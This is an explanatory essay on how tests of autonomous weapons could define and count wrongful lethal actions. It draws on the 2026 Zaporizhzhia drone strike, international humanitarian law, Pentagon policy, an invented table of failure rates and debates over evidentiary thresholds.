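# Defining and labelling wrongful lethal actions as test outcomes

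## Why is it hard to score a weapon's decision to kill as right or wrong?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An army that wants to field one needs some idea of how often it will use lethal force wrongly. The army can estimate this by running the weapon many times and calculating how often it fails, but someone must first judge whether each use of force was wrongful. The main standard for that judgment is international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. The number of deaths does not determine whether an attack was lawful, because the law permits some attacks that kill civilians and prohibits some that hurt nobody.

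A Russian drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how much a judge may have to find out before giving a verdict.

### What happened in Zaporizhzhia

A small fixed-wing drone flew into the city that day with about five others, none of them transmitting radio signals. Operators had launched the group towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line and had no radio link to it afterwards. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the drone's software chose its target on the way in, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed and struck an apartment block, where the blast fatally injured three people who had taken shelter: Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

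Almost all of this comes from one investigation, which The New York Times published on 24 August 2026. Its reporters relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, lists their grounds for calling the drones autonomous. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Inside, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code, which showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

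The missing antennas are weak evidence of autonomous targeting because a drone without a radio could be flying a preset route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The case for autonomous targeting rests on the code. Meduza adds that the reporters photographed modules from two drones that had failed to explode, and that their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of the findings, as Outlook India (2026) notes. Later coverage, such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' more guarded *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots*, repeats the investigation's findings and adds no independent evidence.

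Accounts differ even on what the drone hit. On the day of the strike, the regional administration reported a hit on the grounds of the station, with two dead and nine wounded. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) placed that strike in the evening, whereas Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, quoted the regional governor on a morning attack. Russian drones attacked several stations that day, so some of these reports may conflate separate hits. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone exploded near a station. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written database entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, reports that it selected and struck one. Someone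 scoring the strike would therefore start from a hit if they used the OECD entry, but from a miss if they used the investigation.

### What the law requires of an attacker

The three main rules for judging an attack are distinction, proportionality and precautions. They appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977 (text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, match each one to rules of customary law, which also bind states that never joined the treaty.

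The principle of distinction, set out in Article 48, allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including any not directed at a specific military objective. Article 52 protects civilian objects, meaning anything that is not a military objective. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Whether a building is a lawful target can therefore change from week to week. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is serving the enemy's war effort, the attacker must presume that it is not.

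Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

Article 57 requires precautions from people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and they must warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

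Much of this wording concerns what the attacker could expect, anticipate and feasibly check before the explosion. The standard is the reasonable commander, an imagined competent officer who decides on the information available at the time. Bruun and colleagues treat it as well established that humanitarian law applies to humans and not to machines. When testers call a weapon's action wrongful, they mean, in shorthand, a use of force that breaches rules binding the people behind it.

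### Four verdicts on one strike

A tester scoring the 6 July strike could defend at least four verdicts, each of which depends on a fact missing from the public record.

It could be a guidance fault. Rzeczpospolita describes the drone dropping steeply towards the station and hitting the wall of the building next to it, which sounds as if the drone had picked its target and failed to reach it. To confirm that, an investigator would need the aim point and the flight path over the last seconds, and would have to rule out that the defenders knocked the drone off course. They may have done so, since Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reports that Ukrainian forces stopped 58 drones over the city within a day.

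The software may also have picked the wrong target. The propane tanks are only the "most likely" target in the reports because they were inferred from what the drone had learned to recognise. To establish what it recognised on this approach, an investigator would need the final camera frames and the program's output for them. If the software mistook part of the apartment building for a tank, the drone hit the object it had selected.

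The Ukrainian authorities treated the day's attacks as a crime, and Irtafax mentions a criminal case for violating the laws and customs of war, combined with intentional killing. An attack can be a crime even if the drone hits its target and its software works correctly. If the petrol station was a civilian object, sending a drone against it breached Articles 48 and 52, and a clean hit on the propane tanks would have been just as unlawful. It is not known what role, if any, the station played in the war. The energy group Naftogaz regards petrol stations as civilian infrastructure on which ambulances, buses and rescue crews depend, as Censor.NET reported in *In first seven months of 2026, Russian Federation destroyed 37 petrol stations* (2026).

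A defender of the strike would call it a lawful attack that went astray, and would argue that the station was a military target because armies need fuel. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) counts more than 150 stations destroyed in three months, mostly 30 to 50 km from the border and the front line. The Kyiv Independent's *Last gas station between Kharkiv, Poltava destroyed as Russian attacks kill 9* (2026) describes strikes on stations along one of the two main logistics routes from Kyiv to the eastern front. These reports make a military purpose for the campaign plausible, but they do not show that this station met the test in Article 52 on the day of the strike.

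Anyone defending the attack would have to show that military vehicles refuelled at the site or were about to, and what advantage the attackers expected from burning it. The number of civilians the operators should have expected nearby depends partly on the time of the attack, and the first reports disagree about the time. This type of drone's past miss rate would also matter, because Article 57 covers the choice of weapon. Ukrainian officials cited by Meduza say Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so someone on the Russian side may well know that rate.

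The miss is little help in choosing between the two legal verdicts, even though it is the most visible part of the strike. If the station was a civilian object, the attack would have been unlawful even with a direct hit, and the miss alone would not make the attack unlawful if the station was a military objective and the attackers had taken proper care. Both verdicts can also apply to the same strike, since a drone can suffer a guidance fault during an unlawful attack. A tester who can record only one verdict per strike then has to choose between them.

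Even complete logs would not remove all of the difficulty. According to Hindustan Times, the operators chose the destination but no particular object there, and the software was to look for anything of a kind it had learned to recognise. Bruun and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether this counts as directing an attack at a "specific military objective". Some hold that a class of targets is specific enough, and others that an autonomous weapon must be directed at one particular target. On the stricter view, the strike could be indiscriminate even if every tank at the station was a lawful target. Article 57 also requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but without a radio link, no human could do so after launch. Lawyers with the same evidence could disagree about whether launching such a weapon over a city was itself a failure to take precautions.

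### How this differs from an ordinary test

It is easier to score software on whether it can recognise a tank in a photograph. Whoever assembled the photographs knew the answer for each one before the software ran. The answer depends only on what the photograph shows, not on what else happened the day it was taken, and anyone competent can check it.

Tests of real weapons can work this way too. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested AI-guided drones, Hindustan Times reports. The target was a light armoured vehicle on the move. From a distance of 500 metres or more, each drone had to find it, lock on and hit it with no input from the pilot. Observers can measure the distance and see whether the drone hits the vehicle. But the test doesn't assess whether anyone should attack the vehicle, because the ministry says a human decides that.

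When a weapon chooses its own target, the camera image isn't enough to determine whether it chose correctly. Two petrol stations can look identical from the air even though only one fuels army trucks. Someone has to work out the right answer case by case, often after the event and from partial records.

An *engagement* is one occasion, in a test or in combat, on which a weapon could use force, whether or not it does. A *wrongful lethal action* is a use of lethal force that breaches the standard chosen for the test. A *label* is a judge's verdict on one engagement, such as wrongful, not wrongful or disputed. *Ground truth* is the set of labels that testers treat as correct when they score a system. The term suits photographs of tanks but is a little misleading for killings, because those labels come from people applying a *reference standard*. This is a procedure whose verdict everyone in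 the test has agreed to accept, such as review by a panel that follows written rules.

The *failure rate* is the number of wrongful lethal actions divided by the number of engagements. The *apparent failure rate* uses the judges' labels, including any mistakes. The *true failure rate* is the rate the judges would have found by applying the same reference standard without error.

The score for the Zaporizhzhia group depends heavily on whether the petrol station is labelled a military objective or a civilian object. Suppose each of the roughly six drones counts as one engagement and all six attacked the station. If the station was a military objective and the attackers had met their other duties, none of the six actions was wrongful. If it was a civilian object, arguably all six were, although only one drone is known to have killed anyone.

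### Why one label matters so much when failures are rare

If a weapon fails often, one wrong label barely changes its measured rate of wrongful lethal actions. With 2,000 such actions in 10,000 engagements, the rate is 20 per cent, and changing one verdict moves it to 19.99 or 20.01 per cent.

No army would knowingly field a weapon that often killed wrongfully, so the rates that matter are near zero. Suppose a weapon has one wrongful lethal action in 10,000 engagements, a rate of 0.01 per cent. If the judges reconsider that action and decide it was a lawful attack that went astray, the observed rate drops to zero. If they let it stand but decide that one of the other 9,999 engagements was also wrongful, the rate doubles to 0.02 per cent, although the weapon and its actions are the same in both cases.

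A pass mark makes this worse. If the buyer will accept at most one wrongful lethal action in 10,000 test engagements, the weapon passes with one and fails with two, so the fate of the whole programme can depend on how judges label a single disputed strike. If exactly one engagement really was wrongful, the judges have 9,999 chances to mark one of the others as wrongful by mistake and only one chance to miss the real failure. An army that expected 100,000 engagements in a war, and took the observed rate at face value, would forecast ten wrongful lethal actions for each one counted in the test.

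## What exactly should a test count as a failure?

Before testers can find one failure in 10,000 engagements, they must agree on which events count as failures. There are at least six candidate definitions. The simplest requires only a count of dead civilians, while the most demanding depends on what someone knew or wanted before the launch.

### Counting what happened

Testers could count every engagement in which the weapon kills a civilian as a failure. Outsiders can check the count without seeing military files, and nobody has to interpret a treaty. The Zaporizhzhia strike would be a failure whatever role the petrol station played in the war. But the count would include attacks that were lawful despite the deaths, and it would omit an attack on civilians that missed.

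Engineers may prefer to count attacks on unintended targets, which include mistakes that involve no civilians. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes one from August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos mentions no harm to civilians, so a count of civilian deaths would not have included this mistake.

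Testers could also count every attack on a civilian or a civilian object as a failure, whatever anyone intended or believed at the time. They would have to establish what each target really was, which is easy on a test range because they put the targets there. This count would leave out civilians killed next to a military target, however many there are, and would include mistakes that no careful person could have avoided.

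### Unintended engagements

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's core policy on autonomous weapons, calls an attack on the wrong target an *unintended engagement*. Its glossary defines this as using force against people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to target in a US military operation. The term also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage beyond those consistent with the law of war", the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

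The main part of this definition depends on what people intended. If a commander sends a weapon against a hospital, knowing that it is only a hospital, and the weapon hits it, the attack is plainly unlawful but is not an unintended engagement. The words about collateral damage can cover a strike on the intended military target that kills far more bystanders than the law allows, but not a strike on a civilian target that the commander chose on purpose.

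*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) deals with unlawful orders separately, in its main text, which requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. That duty is distinct from the requirement that the weapon complete engagements in line with the intentions of commanders and operators. The distinction matters when testers use "unintended engagement" to measure wrongful killing, because the term was never meant for that purpose.

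Intention is also harder to determine for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to find enemy supply trucks, and it destroys a civilian truck that looks like one. The commander wanted to hit trucks but had no view about that particular truck, because the weapon found it after launch. The sensible interpretation is that the commander intended to hit only enemy trucks, so the civilian truck was an unintended target. Testers need to record this interpretation before the test, or two of them may score the same strike differently.

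The directive's 2012 version covered only force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*. The 2023 version drops the damage requirement, so a shot at the wrong vehicle counts even if it misses. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The new text was still not public in late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

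### Counting broken rules

The remaining three definitions compare the engagement with a set of rules. *Rules of engagement* are an army's own orders about when, where and how its troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for example by banning all fire near schools, so an attack can be lawful and still break them. They also differ between armies and missions, so if two countries test the same weapon and each counts breaches of its own rules, their failure rates are not comparable.

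A breach of humanitarian law is a more stable standard because the same main rules bind every army, but it is the hardest of the six to apply.

For the war crimes most relevant here, the International Criminal Court requires proof that the attacker intended to hit civilians or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. An attack can be reckless, and therefore unlawful, without meeting that test. Software has no intent or knowledge in this legal sense, so counting war crimes can help assess the people giving the orders but is a poor way to assess the weapon.

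### Judging the decision or the damage

The reasonable-commander standard judges the decision to attack. Corn, a former US Army lawyer, argues in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (2024) that a mistaken attack is therefore a violation only if the mistake came from unreasonable decision-making.

Corn gives two reasons for building the law this way. First, commanders often cannot control how an attack turns out, so a duty never to be wrong would be impossible to meet. He cites work by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal on the procedure US forces use to estimate collateral damage before a strike. About 1 per cent of operations that followed it still caused such damage, through misidentification, malfunction or human error. Second, if bad results alone made attacks unlawful, enemy fighters would have more to gain from hiding among civilians.

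The International Criminal Court's definitions follow the same logic. To convict someone of attacking civilians, prosecutors must prove that the accused intentionally directed an attack at civilians, but not that anyone was hurt. Despite its name, the crime of "excessive incidental death, injury, or damage" also doesn't require actual harm; launching the attack with the necessary knowledge is enough. Corn contrasts both crimes with wilful killing, for which somebody must have died. So a commander who expects a massacre and launches anyway is guilty even if every bystander escapes, and dozens of deaths don't make a commander guilty who reasonably expected little harm.

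Corn still treats the results of an attack as circumstantial evidence. Civilian deaths can justify an investigation and even a charge, but they seldom prove guilt by themselves, because there is usually another explanation. His example is the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, who had ordered his artillery to attack the city of Knin. A whole city is not a military objective, so the order and the damage to civilian property looked like proof of a crime. Gotovina's artillery commander then explained that the army had already picked out military targets in the city, and that he understood the order to mean those targets.

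Corn does accept that the results may be close to conclusive if a strike kills civilians in a place with nothing of military value and there is no sign of an honest mistake. He finds this much less likely for proportionality, because a judge also has to know what the attacker hoped to gain. His clearest case is an attack on an army field kitchen in a primary school. The kitchen is a lawful target, but a commander who knows that the school is full of children and that the attack will probably kill or wound dozens of them must know that the harm is excessive.

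All of this concerns criminal trials, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Testers can accept weaker proof because nobody goes to prison as a result of a test, and they may have logs that a prosecutor would struggle to obtain. Both make it easier to establish what happened before the shot, but a legal label still applies to the decision.

### One weapon, six failure rates

Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to attack enemy supply trucks along a road and records 1,000 engagements. Its rules of engagement forbid firing within 300 metres of a school. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the number of engagements that count as failures under the definition at the top of the column.

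| What happened | Engagements | Civilian killed | Unintended target | Target really civilian | Rules of engagement broken | Humanitarian law broken | War crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon holds fire, or hits army trucks and harms no civilian | 969 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It hits an army truck and kills civilians nearby; the attackers took proper care and the expected harm was not excessive | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
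| It hits an enemy tank instead of a truck; no civilian is hurt | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It hits a civilian van that every feasible check had indicated was an army truck; the driver dies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It hits an army truck 200 metres from an empty school; no civilian is hurt | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Operators skip an easy check that the targets are military; the weapon happens to hit an army truck and no civilian is hurt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
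| It hits an army truck between a school and a busy market; the planners overlooked an obvious and excessive risk, and civilians die | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A commander sets it to attack a bus he knows to be civilian; it misses and nobody is hurt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **16** | **10** | **5** | **7** | **6** | **1** |
| **Failure rate** | | **1.6%** | **1.0%** | **0.5%** | **0.7%** | **0.6%** | **0.1%** |

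Depending on the definition of failure, the same weapon and the same events give a failure rate of anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 per cent. Definitions that give similar rates can also count different engagements. Five targets were actually civilian and six engagements broke humanitarian law, but only the attack on the bus is on both lists. None of the ten attacks on unintended targets was among the six breaches of humanitarian law. (Including the collateral damage wording in the Pentagon's definition would add the two market strikes to the ten, for a total of 12.) Only the war crimes all appear on another list, since a war crime of this kind is also a breach of humanitarian law.

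The legal count includes four engagements that harmed no civilian and leaves out 14 that killed at least one. In this example, people were at fault in all six breaches. Operators skipped a check, planners overlooked a market and a commander chose a bus as a target. The legal count omits the software's own mistakes, which involved the tanks and the vans.

That would change after a few strikes on vans, because the army would then know that its software confuses vans with trucks. If it kept launching the weapon on roads full of vans without fixing the software, it could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify its targets. A lawyer might then label the next four van strikes as breaches, which would raise the legal count from 6 to 10 with no change in the software.

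### The case for counting harm

Bereaved families and people who see pictures of a strike judge it by the harm, and few of them would accept that a weapon which killed 16 times had failed only six times. There is also a practical objection to legal labels, based largely on points Corn makes. He concedes that the effects of an attack are nearly always the main information available to the public, and that direct evidence of an attacker's state of mind is hard to get. The attacker usually holds that evidence, and Corn asks whether a court should draw conclusions against a defendant who resists handing it over.

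An outsider could check many of the table's 16 deadly engagements by visiting the sites and talking to witnesses, but would need the army's targeting files to check the six breaches. Four of the six hurt no civilians, so people outside the army might never hear of them. An army or manufacturer that controls the files therefore has a good deal of control over a decision-based failure rate.

Legal labels can also make a poor weapon look better than it is. Whether a mistake was reasonable depends on the information available, so a weapon with a blurred camera may make more excusable mistakes than one with a sharp camera. The duty to choose weapons that reduce civilian harm limits this problem, but only where a better weapon was a feasible choice.

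Measuring failure by harm makes the result depend on luck. The passengers on the bus survived because the weapon missed, and a test that scored the attack as a success would reward bad aim. A test range also has no civilians to kill, so testers would have to estimate deaths from dummies or blast models. The legal label is still hard to check, but these problems show why a body count can't replace it. If the question is whether a weapon's use of force was *wrongful*, the label has to be based on the decision to use force. Testers can address much of the objection to the legal label by also recording, for every engagement, who was harmed, what the target really was and what the commander intended. Anyone who prefers the measure in another column of the table could then calculate it from those records.

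### When the weapon holds fire

People can also die because a weapon doesn't fire. For example, an autonomous gun guarding a shelter against drones might detect an attack drone and have a clear, lawful shot, but hold fire, and the drone kills the people inside. A wrongful lethal action is a use of force, so this outcome isn't one and is better called a *wrongful failure to act*.

Humanitarian law gives testers little help in deciding whether not firing counts as a failure, because its rules on attacks restrain attackers and rarely oblige anyone to shoot. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires each side to protect civilians under its control as far as feasible, but it does not require a given weapon to fire at a given moment. If the gun's failure to fire was wrong, that is mainly because someone had assigned it to protect the shelter.

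Under Directive 3000.09, the gun has failed, because the glossary's definition of "failure" includes the "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The directive also calls for failures to be minimised, which the same entry explains as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting mission objectives, and not as "never engaging targets". The reference to the mission is evidently there because a weapon could avoid every unintended engagement by never firing, but the directive does not require anyone to count the people whom such a weapon fails to save.

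US policy on counter-drone weapons has moved further towards treating inaction as a risk. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using these weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also required a signed explanation for every rejected request. The memorandum covers how officials approve equipment, so it is only loosely comparable to a weapon holding fire.

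Testers who want to count failures to act need strict conditions. The weapon must have had the task of protecting the people who died, and a lawful shot must have been available. The threat must have been imminent, and firing must have been likely to stop it. Without these conditions, the weapon in the invented example would be held responsible for every shell on every ammunition truck that got past it. Even with these conditions, the judges have to decide what would have happened if the weapon had fired, which no log can record.

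The effect on the count can be large. Suppose the weapon on the road also had orders to protect a village, and in eight of the 969 apparently uneventful engagements it did not fire on a truck full of gunmen, who drove on and killed villagers. Adding those eight to the six breaches of humanitarian law gives 14 failures and raises the rate from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

Tests should report wrongful lethal actions and wrongful failures to act separately, because the total can hide a difference that matters to a buyer. Developers can usually make a weapon hold fire more often by requiring more certainty before it shoots, which tends to reduce wrongful lethal actions and increase failures to act. Suppose a version that requires more certainty has 2 wrongful lethal actions and 12 wrongful failures to act in 1,000 engagements, while a version that requires less has 10 and 4. Both have 14 failures, but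 the second is five times as likely to use force wrongfully. Counting only wrongful lethal actions would also mislead a buyer, because a weapon that never fired would get the best possible score. Once both counts are reported, the buyer has to decide openly how many failures to protect people are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful attack.

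## Which parts of the law can a test settle as fact?

In a simulation, the author decides what is true. If the script makes a man an enemy soldier, he is one, and nobody has to examine wreckage to prove it. This removes much of the uncertainty that surrounded the Zaporizhzhia strike. But the script can specify what the man is doing without settling whether the law allows anyone to shoot him for it.

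The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published a large collection of such scripts in 2026. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes possible uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. By design, it gives no legal conclusions and leaves each country to apply its own reading of the law. UNIDIR's earlier research had found that many disagreements about how the law applies to these weapons are really older disagreements about the law itself, and a more realistic simulator would not resolve those.

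### Distinction

Some targets are military by nature, such as warships, military radars and missiles. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), armies today mostly use autonomous weapons against these targets, generally where there are no civilians. If a test script puts an enemy radar on a hill and the weapon hits it, there is little to dispute under the rule of distinction. The same is true if the weapon hits an enemy soldier who is fit and fighting.

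Other people are harder to classify. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. A test writer can settle that by putting the bomb in the script. But a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about when that period starts and ends. If the weapon shoots the person on the walk home after burying the bomb, two lawyers who accept every fact in the script may still label the shot differently.

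Members of armed groups raise a similar problem. Schmitt and Schauss think an attacker may target any member of such a group, apart from medical and religious personnel. The ICRC's guidance limits this to members whose continuing role involves combat. A script can establish that a woman belongs to the group and only cooks for it, but the label for killing her depends on which view the test adopts.

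The law also protects fighters who are surrendering, or who are too badly wounded or sick to fight. The ICRC (2026) has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people put these fighters at risk. A test author can specify a leg wound and a rifle two metres away, but if the wounded man starts crawling towards the rifle, a judge has to decide whether he is still out of the fight.

For *dual-use* objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, a test's author can specify how the object is used, but this doesn't settle whether attacking it is lawful. Schmitt and Schauss describe a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross in future, but it is unclear whether destroying it would make any real difference to the enemy. The test's author can specify how many troops will cross, when, and how long a detour would take them. Someone must still decide whether the delay amounts to the "definite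 military advantage" that Article 52 requires.

Testers could avoid the problem by using only extreme cases, such as a bridge that carries all of an army's supplies or one that no soldier will ever cross. Judges would probably agree on how to label these cases, but the test would show little about how the weapon handles ordinary bridges.

### How much doubt is too much?

Whoever writes the simulation knows who everyone in it is, but the weapon and its commander do not. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilians. Read literally, these rules would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have never fought that way. The diplomats who drafted the treaty in the 1970s did not specify how much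 doubt should rule out an attack.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) shows that national standards differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation.

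In 2023, the US Department of Defense changed its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. The original 2015 text denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy. The manual now calls the presumption the starting point for a good-faith judgement. The Lieber Institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* questions whether it adds anything to the existing good-faith standard. The new text lets a tester label a shot as wrongful when the attacker knows nothing about the person targeted, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be when the attacker has some.

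That gap can decide the result of a test. Suppose a weapon fires one shot at each of 100 people, each time with 85 per cent confidence that the person is a fighter. If that confidence is accurate, about 15 of the shots hit civilians. If the law requires only 80 per cent confidence, none of the 100 shots is wrongful on this ground, including the 15 or so that hit civilians. If it requires 90 per cent, all 100 are wrongful, including the 85 or so that hit fighters. In both cases, the number of wrongful shots would be the same however many civilians the weapon hit.

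A test can establish whether the 85 per cent figure is accurate, but not whether 85 per cent is enough. The test's author knows who each person was. If only 70 of the 100 turn out to be fighters, the software is probably overconfident, and a commander who learns this can no longer rely on its figure.

Schmitt and Schauss argue that no fixed percentage exists. In their view, attackers may accept more uncertainty as the value of the target rises. They express this as a formula, which becomes quite simple if one assumes that every shot kills and that killing a real fighter always brings the expected benefit:

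*A* × *p* > *H* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the person is a fighter, *A* is the military value of killing that fighter, and *H* is the weight given to killing a civilian by mistake. The attack is lawful if the left side is larger. If a mistaken killing weighs four times as much as the military gain, *p* must be above 80 per cent, and if it weighs nine times as much, above 90 per cent. Choosing between the two thresholds in the example therefore means choosing how heavily to weigh a civilian's life. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulas for actual calculations, since nobody can measure these values precisely.

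The formula would also permit a shot at someone who was 70 per cent likely to be a civilian if the target were valuable enough for *A* to be three times *H*. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, had already objected to this kind of balancing because it can allow soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians. Schmitt and Schauss rule out attacks based on speculation but set no minimum probability.

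Haque requires at least that the soldier reasonably believe the person is a combatant, but he doesn't express this minimum as a percentage. Above it, how certain the soldier must be depends on how bad a mistake would be in each direction, and Haque gives extra weight to the moral difference between killing an innocent person and failing to stop a killer. Schmitt and Schauss illustrate his view with three armed men. A soldier needs the least certainty if the men seem about to attack a much larger group, more if they threaten a group of about their own size, and the most if they pose no immediate threat. A soldier who can't reach the required level must hold fire.

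*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, rejects the extra weight that Haque gives to killing over letting die. It also proposes a simpler minimum, the preponderance of the evidence, which usually means more likely than not. All 100 shots would meet that minimum. On Haque's approach, a judge might accept 85 per cent for 20 shots at men about to storm a village but not for 80 shots at men who threatened nobody, and those 80 would then be wrongful.

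Someone usually sets an autonomous weapon's required confidence in advance. Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives onto them. People decide before launch which radar signals count as hostile and how closely a detected signal must match them. If the 100 shots came from a weapon set up this way, all 100 labels could depend on one human decision about the threshold.

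### Precautions

Article 57 requires attackers to make every feasible check. Testers therefore have to record which checks the attackers could have made but did not, so that a judge can assess the attackers' precautions.

Sari divides an attacker's verification of a target into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one that was checked. Logs can show much about the first, second and fourth steps, but the third, deciding whether the law allows the attack, is a legal judgement even if the logs are perfect.

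"Feasible" also mixes fact with judgement. It means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Sari lists some of the military considerations, including danger to the attacker's own troops and competing demands for scarce reconnaissance equipment.

Suppose a weapon is circling above a truck. A second pass would take 40 seconds and carry a 5 per cent risk of losing the truck in a tunnel. Calling in another drone would take ten minutes and leave a patrol elsewhere without cover. The test's author can fix these numbers and specify that either check would have revealed children in the back. Most judges would probably expect the second pass, but they may disagree about the other drone. The children's presence does not settle whether either check was required, because the duty is to make a proper effort, not to be right every time.

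Some of the most important precautions come before launch. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, imagines a weapon that correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. Testers can measure both rates, but neither determines whether using the weapon is lawful. Trumbull argues that the operators could greatly reduce the danger by launching it at night, when the buses are almost certainly empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. If the weapon hits a bus, a judge needs to know whether the operators had these options and used them.

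Lawyers also disagree about when the checks must be complete. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must assess every possible strike at that point. Sari argues that the duty to verify continues until someone or something has identified the specific target. Testers should record which checks were available at launch and which were available during the flight, so that a judge can apply either view.

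### Proportionality

A proportionality assessment starts with the civilian harm the attacker could reasonably foresee. The London think tank Chatham House (2018) explains that the attacker then gives that harm a weight and compares it with the weight of the expected military advantage.

A simulation can do much of the first step. Testers could run the same strike 1,000 times with small changes in the wind, the aim and the position of bystanders, and find that it kills three civilians on average. They would still have to decide which harms to count. Chatham House counts disease as injury and sees no reason in principle to leave out mental harm, although mental harm is hard to measure at present.

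The author can also stipulate the military advantage. In a real war, a commander has to guess what destroying a rocket launcher will achieve, but the author can write into the script that the launcher would otherwise fire on a barracks at dawn and kill about ten soldiers.

None of this shows whether three dead civilians are *excessive*. Sloane points out in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* that proportionality requires people to weigh things that have no common unit. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who denies that there is any formula "such as that 2.7 enemy lives equal one of ours".

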